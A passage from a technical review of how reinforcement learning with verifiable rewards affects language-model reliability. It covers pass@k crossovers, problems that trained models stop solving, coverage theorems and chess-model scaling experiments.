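| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | visible, not certified |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | certified |

The 8,000-token limit hid a crossover here and exaggerated the benefit of training. More than half of DeepScaleR's single-attempt lead at that limit disappeared once the starting model had enough tokens to finish its answers.

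On programming problems, a tight token limit had the opposite effect. At 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their starting model when given one attempt, and there was no certified crossover. At 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off about half of the starting model's attempts and 61% to 82% of the trained models' attempts, and the trained models trailed the starting model at every k up to 64.

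Truncation can't explain the Tsinghua curves, though. The 8,000-token limit cut off at most 2% of attempts by the Qwen base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that Yue and colleagues used.

### Two models that cross and two that don't

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems and removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data. Yang then gave four trained models, and the distilled models they started from, 128 attempts at each problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

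| Trained model | Change at k = 1 | Change at k = 128 | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

A lost problem is one that the starting model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. At k = 128, the difference between the curves is gains minus losses, divided by 1,060, so the last column can be calculated from the others.

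Both smaller models have certified crossovers. The first k at which the trained model falls behind its starting model lies between 11 and 61 for DeepScaleR, and between 12 and 63 for ProRL. The token limit still cut off 7.8% of the smaller starting model's attempts, but this would make its lead at large k look smaller than it is.

Neither 7-billion-parameter model shows a supported loss at up to 128 attempts. Wu and colleagues counted more losses than gains for the same two models with thousands of attempts, so the loss may only appear beyond 128. Both models did lose some problems in this audit, but they gained about as many or more, and the curves show only the net change.

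Liu (2026) proved in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that if solution strategies are specialized enough to different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem, whether or not the curves cross. If one strategy dominates the others, the trade-off disappears.

### Equal starting odds, opposite outcomes

Average scores hide the opposite effects that training had on two AIME 2024 problems. The starting model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. When ProRL's attempts are split into two halves of 64, it solves the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and never solves the second in either half, so sampling luck can't account for the gap.

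In all 20 sets of results that Yang tested, problems with the same success rate p before training ended up much further apart than any single curve could explain. Yang therefore rejected a common picture of sharpening, in which a problem's starting success rate determines its rate after training, with easier problems improving and the hardest getting worse. The sets included programming problems and models built on Llama and DeepSeek.

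One likely reason is that the starting model's errors are scattered over dozens of answers on some problems and concentrated on one tempting mistake on others. In the exponential tilt, a standard idealized formula for reward training with a KL penalty, the outcome depends on both p and how concentrated the errors are.

The spread in outcomes alone can lower pass@k. Suppose two problems both start at p = 0.01, and training raises one to 0.8 and drops the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. Yang removed the spread from a fitted model of the results by giving all problems with the same starting p their average outcome. This eliminated ProRL's crossover and moved DeepScaleR's from k = 23 to k = 51.

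So training doesn't lower the success rate on every hard problem. The starting model solved 27 of the competition problems exactly once in 128 attempts. Of these, DeepScaleR never solved 59% and ProRL never solved 44%. On the problems they still solved, the median success rate was seven times higher than before.

### Wrong answers that stick

A locked prompt is a task that the base model sometimes solves but the trained model always gets wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Each of the smaller models had 33 locked prompts among the competition problems, or 3.1% of the set. The share was about 2% in the other comparisons with a visible crossover that Yang broke down this way.

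Removing these problems made every crossover disappear, but partly as a matter of arithmetic, since a set with no losses can't show a deficit at the largest k. The control is more informative because it removed an equal number of problems that were just as hard for the starting model but that the trained model could still solve, and both certified crossovers remained.

Yang then read the failed attempts. Over 99% of the attempts on locked prompts finished normally with a clearly marked answer, and the checker hadn't missed any correct answers. A single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of attempts on the locked competition problems, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that hadn't locked. For DeepScaleR, this answer was the starting model's most common mistake about half the time. A majority vote over many attempts would therefore tend to select the wrong answer.

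One locked problem asks for the volume left in a unit cube after removing every point within a taxicab distance of 3/5 from any corner. The region around each corner has a volume of 9/250. Subtracting eight of these gives 89/125, which is wrong because neighboring regions overlap along the cube's 12 edges. Counting the overlaps only once gives 179/250. The starting model reached this answer once in 128 attempts, while DeepScaleR answered 89/125 in 125 of 128. In one of those 125 attempts, its output identified a point that belonged to two regions but then dropped the correction, stating that "perhaps the initial calculation is correct".

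Some of the 33 losses are probably bad luck. A problem with a 1/128 chance of being solved on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row even if training doesn't affect it, and many of the lost problems had been solved only once or twice. Yang checked 22 locked prompts from an earlier ProRL test on 1,000 problems by sampling each 4,352 times in total. Thirteen still had no success, so 1.3% of the problems in that test were locked in this stricter sense.

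### Handing the model the start of a correct solution

Yang tested whether training had only made the right opening unlikely, in which case supplying that opening should help. For nine of the most stubborn ProRL prompts, Yang gave the trained model opening sections of various lengths from a correct solution by the starting model, and sampled 32 continuations per prompt at each length. No continuation succeeded with 8, 32 or 128 tokens. The success rate was 0.7% with 512 tokens, 2.3% with 2,048 and 17.2% with 4,096. The longest opening was about 70% of the median solution's length. One problem accounted for 32 of the 44 successes at that length, and five were never solved.

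In a simpler setting, most of the difficulty was in choosing the opening. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could see which ones a 3-billion-parameter model stopped finding after training. Supplying only the first number and operation of openings the trained model rarely chose raised its rate of valid completions from 1.8% to 21.2%. In a second training setup, the rate rose from 10.4% to 18.8%.

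The difference may be due to solution length. A Countdown solution has two or three steps after the opening, whereas ProRL had thousands of tokens in which it could return to its usual mistake. Zhou and Li also found that carrying out the solution became a second bottleneck on longer mathematics problems.

### Controlled runs to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in their data, length of training and much else, so Yang trained five models from one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates. Three of these used groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts respectively, and the fourth used a weaker KL penalty. The fifth model used supervised fine-tuning (next-token training on the worked solutions to 1,405 problems). Yang gave the base model and all five trained models 256 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems, and another 4,096 at each of the 700 hardest.

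All four GRPO models fell behind the base model between k = 178 and k = 234. At k = 4,096 they still trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, while the fine-tuned model led by 24 and had never been behind. The evidence for the GRPO models' deficits is weaker than the evidence for the fine-tuned model's lead. Only the GRPO run with groups of eight had a certified crossover, and at k = 4,096 the bands for all four GRPO models still included zero.

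Fine-tuning preserved coverage but raised pass@1 by only 12 points, compared with 23 for GRPO with groups of eight. Fine-tuning used worked solutions and GRPO did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training rule.

Both methods reduced the variety of final answers, but GRPO reduced it more. The base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers per problem, the fine-tuned model 8.6, and the GRPO models 4.0 to 4.4. On seven problems, the base model and the fine-tuned model each succeeded at least once, while all four GRPO models failed in all 256 attempts. One of these problems required a guaranteed bound from Chebyshev's inequality. The base model gave that bound once in 256 attempts and the fine-tuned model 39 times. All four GRPO models converged on an answer based on the normal distribution, which was already the base model's most common answer.

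Larger groups didn't noticeably help. This result isn't a strong test of the idea that rare successes vanish because training groups don't include them, since even a group of 16 rollouts would include a one-in-256 success only 6% of the time.

### What locked prompts mean for nines

If further training made DeepScaleR solve every competition problem every time, except the 33 of 1,060 still at zero, its average would be 96.9%. Across the models with visible crossovers, 1.8% to 3.1% of problems were locked, so the same calculation gives a maximum of about 97% to 98%. That is one nine of reliability, and two nines (99%) would require at most 1% of tasks to be locked. Under the stricter count for ProRL, the maximum would be 98.7%, still short of two nines.

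Post-training creates this limit. The starting model had solved every one of these problems, and reward training removed that coverage. A better pretrained model wouldn't necessarily help if training broke the same share of its tasks. This contradicts the simplest version of the argument, that reliability after training follows the base model's coverage.

The 97% to 98% figure is an inference from small models on mathematics. Nobody has trained any of these models to perfection on the remaining problems, and further training could make some unsolvable tasks solvable, or the reverse. No comparable count exists for frontier models or for agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

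Developers who watch pass@1 would hardly notice the damage. DeepScaleR's locked prompts had a median success rate of 1.6% before training, so losing all 33 lowers pass@1 by only about 0.05 points. Very high reliability on a single task is similarly hard to measure. Yang points out that 256 attempts are too few to distinguish a success probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, because both usually produce no successes. By the same arithmetic, 256 straight successes are too few to distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99.999%.

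### Ranking algorithms by reliability

Cover@τ, the share of tasks a model solves with probability at least τ, measures reliability more directly than pass@k. Dragoi and colleagues used it to compare five RL algorithms, each applied to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that the ranking changed with τ.

| Algorithm | Integration, Cover@0.2 | Integration, Cover@0.8 | Harder mathematics variants, Cover@0.2 | Harder mathematics variants, Cover@0.8 |
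|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7% | 39.7% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 66.0% | 48.7% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| PPO | 60.0% | 55.7% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| GSPO | 57.7% | 48.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov | 62.0% | 56.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 51.7% | 34.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |

On the integration problems, GRPO had the best pass@1 and the best Cover@0.2, but KL-Cov and PPO were well ahead of it at 0.8, so a developer who chose by pass@1 would have picked a less reliable model. KL-Cov, which restrains the token updates that most reduce the variety of a model's output, also came first at both thresholds on the harder variants. This suggests that preserving variety during training needn't reduce reliability. GRPO-Unlikeliness, which gives extra reward to improbable correct answers, did much worse, so encouraging variety isn't enough by itself. Even the 0.8 threshold is below one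 nine of reliability (0.9), and the tables include no higher threshold.

### Attempts to prevent the loss

Zhou attributes the loss to rare correct answers that training fails to sample in time, and tried protecting the problems most at risk. The method first draws eight rollouts per problem from a frozen copy of the base model. GRPO trains as usual on problems where at least one rollout succeeds. On the rest, a penalty for drifting from the base model replaces the reward. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 on held-out olympiad problems averaged 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for plain GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 also rose, from 25.1% with plain GRPO to 29.0%. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, the number of rarely solved problems lost in training fell from 654 to 91.

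These results need independent confirmation. Zhou reports that plain GRPO lost 654 problems from one category but 201 in total, and these figures can't both be right. Zhou also describes the first plain GRPO run as having 1,000 updates, but its pass@1 and pass@256 on both benchmarks match, to the decimal, those of the 150-step run that Yue and colleagues published.

Stopping training earlier is a simpler remedy. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the same period, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, so hardly any of the gain in reliability carried over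 to new problems.

They also trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts. In their setup a wrong answer earns −1, and a group of eight failures can still produce an update, unlike in GRPO. Training on these problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate.

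*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned. After 512 steps, training on hard problems alone raised pass@128 on OlympiadBench from 68.8% to 69.9%, while training on easy problems lowered it to 66.4% and training on all problems lowered it to 67.9%. The gain was small, and on Minerva all three trained versions ended below the starting model.

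Zhou holds back training on hard problems, while the other two groups train only on hard problems. These approaches are compatible if the damage comes mainly from continued updates on problems the model can already solve, which then spill over to rarer successes elsewhere. An anchor limits the spillover, and training only on hard problems avoids the updates that cause it. Zhou and Li instead repaired some of the damage after training by blending the late layers of their trained Countdown model with those of an earlier checkpoint. The share of valid solutions the model found rose by 37%, with no loss of pass@1.

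Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to "primacy bias" from pretraining, meaning a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. They tested this on a small handwritten-digit classifier whose pretraining data they could control. GRPO training reduced coverage after pretraining in which some digits were much more common than others, but not when it started from a randomly initialized network. The more lopsided the pretraining, the more steps the network needed to learn the rare digits. It did eventually learn them, so in this toy case pretraining affected the speed of reward training but didn't set a fixed limit on what the network could learn.

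When Nguyen and colleagues extended a language model's training on only hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more of the problems that the starting model had never solved. But it also became unable to solve some easier ones, and pass@128 over the whole test set fell.

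## What has been proved about coverage and reward training

An experiment can show that a model failed a task on every attempt, but not whether it would have succeeded with a better algorithm or more resources. Theorems can answer that question, but only for systems much simpler than real language models. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 relate the results of reward training to what pretraining covered. In most of them, reward training can still succeed when coverage is thin, but it requires a lot of resources.

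### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, asked which property of a pretrained model decides whether later training can succeed. They proposed the coverage profile. It compares a model π̂ with a reference distribution π, such as the one that produced the training data:

Cov_N(π ∥ π̂) = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here x is a random prompt and y is a response to it sampled from π. The profile is the share of the reference's responses to which the model assigns at most 1/N of the probability that the reference does, so a lower value means better coverage.

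Suppose each task has a single correct response and the reference always gives it. The ratio is then 1/p, where p is the model's success probability, and Cov_1000 is the share of tasks on which p is 0.001 or less. In the invented population of 1,000 tasks, ten are that hard, so Cov_1000 is 1%.

Chen and colleagues linked this profile to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When an automatic checker provides the score, the success rate of best-of-N is pass@N. If Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M·ln(1/ε), best-of-N falls short of the reference's success rate by at most Cov_M + ε. For example, if Cov_100 and ε are both 1%, 922 attempts are enough to bring the success rate to at most 2 percentage points below the reference's.

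Good coverage is also necessary, but in a weaker sense. For any model and reference, there is some reward function for which best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof constructs one that rewards only the responses that the model is at most 1/(2N) times as likely to produce as the reference is. N attempts by the model then find a rewarded response at most half as often as a single attempt by the reference. A more lenient reward function might accept other responses that the model often produces, so a model with poor coverage of one reference may still succeed on some tasks.

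These results concern sampling and checking, with no training involved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning remain unclear.

### Why next-token prediction improves coverage

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the training text. The part of this loss that a perfect model would avoid is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π̂) over the reference's responses. The coverage profile describes the tail of the same quantity, since it gives the share of responses for which log(π/π̂) is at least log N. An average limits how heavy a tail can be, and for N above e (about 2.7),

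Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

Lowering the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the uncovered share, but for long responses the bound can be too high to be useful. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so 0.01 per token comes to 10 over a 1,000-token response. At N = 1,000 the bound is then about 1.7, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

Coverage can be good even when this bound is useless. Suppose that one response occurs once in 10,000 examples and the training set has 1,000 examples. The response has about a 90% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the observed frequencies will give it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Yet the model leaves only 0.01% of responses uncovered, because the coverage profile weights each response by how often it occurs.

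The main theorem of Chen and colleagues extends this to maximum likelihood, which picks from a family of models the one that makes the training data most probable. Next-token prediction is maximum likelihood applied to text. Whenever a model gives a training example less than 1/N of its true probability, it loses at least ln N of log-likelihood on that example relative to the true distribution. With a million examples and N = 1,000, a model that does this on 1% of them loses at least 69,000 of log-likelihood on those examples. Given enough data for the size of the family, maximum likelihood almost never picks such a model.

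The proof only requires counting the under-covered examples, not measuring how badly the model did on each, so response length has little effect on the bound. This is why coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy as data grows. In one family of simple next-token models, the KL divergence can be as high as H/(4n) for responses of H tokens and n training examples, while the bound on coverage barely depends on H.

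The bounds also suggest how much more data may be needed to add a nine of coverage, which means cutting the uncovered share tenfold. For families with few parameters, the uncovered share falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the amount of data, so a tenfold cut takes about ten times the data. For linear models with very many parameters, the main term falls as 1/√n, so a tenfold cut could take a hundred times the data. Drawing more samples helps less, because part of the bound shrinks only as 1/log N, where N is the number of samples, and the rest may not shrink at all. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 only halves the part that shrinks.

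The theorem gives some support to the idea that pretraining limits how reliable post-training can make a model, but it assumes that the true distribution belongs to the model family and that later tasks resemble the training prompts. It also guarantees coverage only of what the corpus contains, so it gives no guarantee if the corpus has nothing like the correct response. If the corpus gives a correct response one time in ten, the shortfall on the task can be ten times the shortfall in covering the corpus.

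### Pretraining loss as a proxy

Coverage can worsen while the loss keeps falling. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. After initial training on three kinds of graph, they continued training on a mixture of 90% one kind and 10% another, where the two kinds had opposite rules for choosing a path. The model couldn't learn to tell the two kinds apart. Its KL divergence kept falling, but its coverage improved and then worsened, because it fitted the common kind more closely by assigning less probability to the rare kind. The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence had a worse pass@N than an earlier one.

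Common cases dominate the average loss, but the later nines of reliability depend on rare ones, so a developer who uses loss to choose a checkpoint for reinforcement learning could pick the wrong one. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament instead. It compares each checkpoint with every other, counts the examples to which the other gives at least N times as much probability, and selects the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In their graph experiment, the tournament picked better checkpoints for pass@N than loss did. The experiment compared checkpoints of one small model, so it doesn't show that loss is a poor guide for comparing models of very different sizes.

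### What thin coverage costs

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the number of responses an algorithm must sample during reward training from the number a checker must score. An algorithm that explores deliberately can learn from few scores even when coverage is poor, but it needs good coverage to keep the number of samples low. Let C be the largest factor by which the ideal trained model raises the probability of any response relative to the base model. Unless an algorithm scores a large fraction of all possible responses, it must draw on the order of C samples in the worst case, up to a limit that depends on the KL penalty.

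In the proof, only one of many possible responses is good, and the learner doesn't know which. It can search for the weights that would produce that response, which takes exponentially many tries, or sample from the base model until the response turns up. Retraining along the way doesn't help, because the bound holds even if the learner can sample from any version of the model. However, the proof uses a single prompt, so it doesn't account for what the learner might learn from other tasks.

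Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, worked out a price for reliability itself. They studied a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct response. On tasks that the base model solves with probability at least α, a variant of policy gradient (the family of algorithms that includes GRPO) reaches an average failure rate of ε after about

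(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

scored attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant γ measures how clearly the model's features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones. The first term is the cost of finding successes, and the second is the cost of making them reliable. Leaving out γ gives these relative costs:

| Success probability in the base model | One nine | Two nines | Three nines |
|---|---|---|---|
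| 0.3 | 13 | 103 | 1,003 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 10,100 | 11,000 |

When coverage is good, each nine of reliability takes nearly ten times as many attempts as the one before. When coverage is thin, most attempts go to finding successes, and the second and third nines add relatively few. Neither pattern matches Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work. Unlike ordinary GRPO, the algorithm makes further attempts with a frozen copy of the base model, mixed with random tokens, whenever the current model fails. Training therefore can't cut off the algorithm's access to rare successes, the way it seems to with locked prompts.

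For a whole population of tasks, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu replace α with a "likelihood quantile", Q(ε), where ε is the target failure rate. If the tasks are ranked from hardest to easiest, Q(ε) is the base model's success probability on the task a fraction ε of the way along. In the invented population, Q is 0.3 for a target failure rate just above 10%, 0.01 for one just above 1%, and 0.0001 for one just above 0.1%. They proved that, in the worst case, an algorithm that sees only scores for finished responses needs at least about 1/Q(ε) scored attempts. This is a precise version of step 4 of the limit argument, in which reliability after training follows the base model's coverage.

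They also proved something close to step 5. For some task distributions, no pretraining method can beat random guessing on the hardest tasks until there is enough data for pretraining alone to solve them reliably. Until that point, reward training needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with response length, so in practice it adds no nines of reliability. Each further nine takes about ten times as much pretraining data.

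This theorem formalizes the whole limit argument, but its worst case has almost no tasks between those the base model solves and those on which it guesses at random. Real base models have many such tasks, and DeepSeek-R1's roughly fivefold gain on AIME 2024 could not have happened in the worst case. The exponential scaling also disappears in the theorem's setting if the checker scores every step instead of only the finished response.

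### Reward training as an exponential tilt

The theorems so far cover what a learner needs in order to improve, but not why it sometimes gets worse at tasks it could already solve. When a single task is considered alone, the learner shouldn't get worse. Wu and colleagues showed that the ideal result of training with a right-or-wrong reward and a KL penalty is an exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor and lowers the probability of incorrect ones to compensate. This multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^β, where β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

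A task with p = 0.01 needs its odds to rise about 900-fold to reach 90%, and roughly another tenfold for each nine after that. If p is exactly 0, multiplying the odds leaves it at 0. Otherwise p can only rise, so pass@k can't fall at any k. The drops in pass@k in real models must therefore come from something left out of this analysis, such as limited sampling or all tasks sharing one network.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* models that sharing. The model has a fixed list of strategies and chooses strategy j with probability w_j, whatever the task. Strategy j solves task x with probability q_xj, so the success probability on task x is

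p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj

The fitness of a strategy, f_j, is its average success over all tasks. After training for a time τ, the new share of each strategy is proportional to

w_j · e^(τ f_j)

Strategies with high average success gain share, and the others lose it. The formula is exact for an idealized learner that knows every average reward, and GRPO followed it very closely in Liu's simulations.

Take two equally common tasks and two strategies. Strategy A always solves task 1 and never solves task 2. Strategy B never solves task 1 and solves task 2 half the time. Their fitnesses are 0.5 and 0.25. If the base model uses each strategy half the time, training has this effect:

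| Training time τ | Share of strategy A | Success on task 1 | Success on task 2 | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 97.1% |
| 8.8 | 90% | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 70.1% |
| 18.4 | 99% | 99% | 0.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| 27.6 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.05% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

Pass@1 rises, but pass@10 falls sharply. The base model already scores higher at k = 2, with 59% against 54% for the model in the second row.

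Before training, the model was reliable at neither task. By the third row of the same table, it solves task 1 with two nines, so the share of tasks it solves at least 99% of the time has risen from zero to one half. A user who gets one attempt and has no checker would prefer the trained model, while a user who can check answers and retry ten times would prefer the base model. But each new nine on task 1 cuts success on task 2 about tenfold, which rules out high reliability on both tasks.

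### When a gain must cost something

Liu asks when an update can raise pass@1 without lowering success on any task, and calls such an update a free lunch. The example has no free lunch. If task 2 counts double, both strategies have the same weighted score, since A scores 1 × 1 and B scores 2 × 0.5. Moving probability between them leaves the weighted total unchanged, so a gain on one task always means a loss on the other. Liu proved that, in general, a free lunch is impossible exactly when some set of positive weights on the tasks gives all strategies equal scores.

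If every strategy has some tasks that no other strategy can solve, a condition called exclusive specialization, then any change in the strategies' shares of probability lowers success on some tasks. The shares always add up to 1, so any change takes probability from at least one strategy, and success falls on the tasks that only that strategy solves.

A model can get worse at some task without its pass@k curve crossing the base model's. To guarantee a crossing, Liu adds a second condition, fine coverage, under which only strategies whose fitness is below the base model's pass@1 can solve the hardest task. The tilt always reduces the share of those strategies, so the trained model is less likely to solve that task. At large k, both models almost certainly solve the easier tasks at least once, so the difference between them depends on the hardest task, and the base model must overtake the trained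 one. In the example, strategy B has a fitness of 0.25, below the base model's pass@1 of 0.375.

Without fine coverage, the hardest task may have a backup strategy with high fitness, in which case the losses occur on other tasks. In one set of Liu's simulations of this kind, 96% of cases had a loss on at least one task, but the curves crossed in only 15%.

Exclusive specialization is a strong condition, and having a best strategy for each task isn't enough. Liu gives an example with two specialists and a near-generalist. Each specialist always solves its own task, solves the other specialist's task 90% of the time, and solves a third task half the time. The near-generalist always solves the third task and solves each specialist's task 96% of the time. Each strategy is the best at one task, yet moving probability from the specialists to the near-generalist in the right proportions leaves success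 on the first specialist's task unchanged and improves it on the other two tasks.

The clearest exception is a dominating strategy, one at least as good as every other strategy on every task. Concentrating on it raises success on all of them. Suppose the base model in the two-task example spends 1% of its attempts on a strategy C that always solves both tasks, and divides the rest equally between A and B. Success on task 2 starts at 26% and dips to about 21% early in training, as the model uses A more and B less. The model then shifts to C, and by τ = 20 it solves both tasks at least 99.7% of the time. Someone who stopped training at the dip would report a trade-off that longer training removes. If real models have anything like strategy C, perhaps a habit of checking an answer before giving it, training could make many tasks reliable at once even if the base model rarely uses that strategy.

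Developers can also limit the damage by requiring that no task fall below a set share of its starting success rate. If that share is half, the best allowed result in the original example, with no strategy C, is 75% on task 1 and 12.5% on task 2, for a pass@1 of 43.75%. If they allow no loss on any task, exclusive specialization prevents any gain.

### A fixed list of strategies

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the reasoning frontier and can only move along it. Much of that conclusion comes from the setup, which fixes the list of strategies and each strategy's chance of solving each task. Training can then change only how often the model uses each strategy. In a real network, an update changes the weights, which could make one strategy work better or combine parts of two into a new one. The theorem doesn't rule out such changes, because the setup can't represent them.

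The conditions are also hard to meet in a language model. Exclusive specialization requires strategies that have exactly zero chance of solving some tasks. Liu offers a relaxed version that allows a small chance, but the allowed chance shrinks as the number of strategies grows. If each of 1,001 strategies solves its own tasks half the time, its chance of solving the tasks reserved for any other strategy must be below 1 in 4,000. Strategies that use general skills such as algebra would easily exceed that limit.

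Fine coverage has a related problem because the paper's appendix assumes that every strategy has some chance on every task. Under that assumption, fine coverage would require every strategy's fitness to be below the base model's pass@1, which is impossible because that pass@1 is an average of those fitnesses. The conclusion probably still holds if the zero chances become tiny ones, since a tiny chance for strategy A on task 2 would hardly change the table above, but the proof as written doesn't cover that case.

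Liu relies on Zhou's plain GRPO results for evidence from a real model. These results match the Tsinghua group's published figures, so they add no independent support.

### Zero probability and too little probability

Probabilities of exactly zero matter in these proofs, but language models rarely assign them. To generate each token, a model uses a softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities that are all above zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, every finite response that the generation rules allow therefore has a nonzero probability. The rules can still produce exact zeros, for example when a length limit is too short for any solution or when the sampling method discards unlikely tokens at each step.

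A model can give a correct answer a positive probability that is still too small to be useful. If a model chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens, it would produce one particular 100-token answer with probability 10^−500. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu classify tasks by how fast the probability shrinks as responses get longer. If it shrinks no faster than a polynomial, they count the task as within the base model's support, and the amount of training needed stays manageable. If the model does hardly better than uniform guessing, the amount needed can grow exponentially. For a developer with a fixed budget, the practical threshold is a probability of roughly one divided by the number of rollouts available for the task.

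A finite number of attempts can't distinguish a success probability of zero from a very small one. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is still about 0.00037, or 1 in 2,700. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu estimated that the likelihood quantile on the hardest MATH500 problems was zero for both Qwen3-8B and its base model. They concluded that post-training had not extended the model's support, but the estimate is equally consistent with success probabilities too small to show up in their samples.

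How small p is affects what a developer should do next. At p = 10^−6, a task needs about 3 million rollouts for a 95% chance of one success, which takes a lot of compute but is possible when attempts are short and easy to check. At p = 10^−500, no practical amount of sampling will help, so the developer first has to raise p through better pretraining, worked solutions, or transfer from tasks the model can already solve.

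## Chess models that measure how pretraining scale affects reinforcement learning

Step 5 of the limit argument is that pretraining determines how quickly a model gains nines of reliability. To test this, researchers have to pretrain many models on different amounts of data, put each one through the same reinforcement learning, and compare the results. This would cost far too much with full-sized language models, so Li, Shen and colleagues used chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Their study, which appeared in July 2026 and was revised in November, is the most direct test of step 5 so far.

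The experiment is affordable in chess because a program can check every move, records of human games are plentiful, and a model with 20 million parameters can solve some puzzles. The 7-billion-parameter model in the Tsinghua experiments was 350 times as large.

### From human games to puzzles

The models use the same kind of network as ordinary language models, but they read and write chess moves instead of words. Four tokens describe each move (the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special event such as check), and the vocabulary has 81 tokens. Li and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in games that people played on the website Lichess in 2022.

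They then fine-tuned each model on 33,000 chess puzzles, so reinforcement learning did not start from base models in the strict sense. For each puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters had proposed many continuations, and a program had merged them into a tree and written it out branch by branch. The models learned to write out a tree like this and then choose the best line in it. In the last stage, they trained the models with GRPO on 62,300 puzzles, using groups of eight rollouts. Each puzzle has one correct solution, often several moves long, and a rollout earned a reward of 1 only if every move matched.

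Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four of the ten model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each from several pretraining checkpoints, for 36 combinations in all. The 1,480 test puzzles fall into five levels of difficulty. To keep the test fair, they deleted every pretraining game that passed through a position from the puzzles.

The fine-tuning traces came from the 200-million-parameter model, so the two smaller models learned partly from a stronger one. Such distillation can add coverage, which makes the effect of pretraining harder to isolate. But every checkpoint received the same traces, so differences between checkpoints of the same size still come from pretraining.

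### The joint law

Li and colleagues summarized the runs in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and C_RL is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in that stage. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and L is the pretraining loss on human games held out from training. C_ref is a reference amount of compute, fixed at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

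The first term, f(L), is the predicted pass@1 when C_RL equals the reference amount, because the second term is then zero. The fitted f(L) is roughly 0.03 + 130·e^(−12.85L), so each drop of 0.054 in the loss L doubles the exponential term, which is the part that depends on pretraining.

The second term contains the slope, g(N, T), which is the gain in pass@1 from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The slope rises with the logarithm of T and, more weakly, with the logarithm of N. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens increases this gain by a little under 2 percentage points. More pretraining therefore raises the level that a model reaches and also makes pass@1 improve faster with RL compute.

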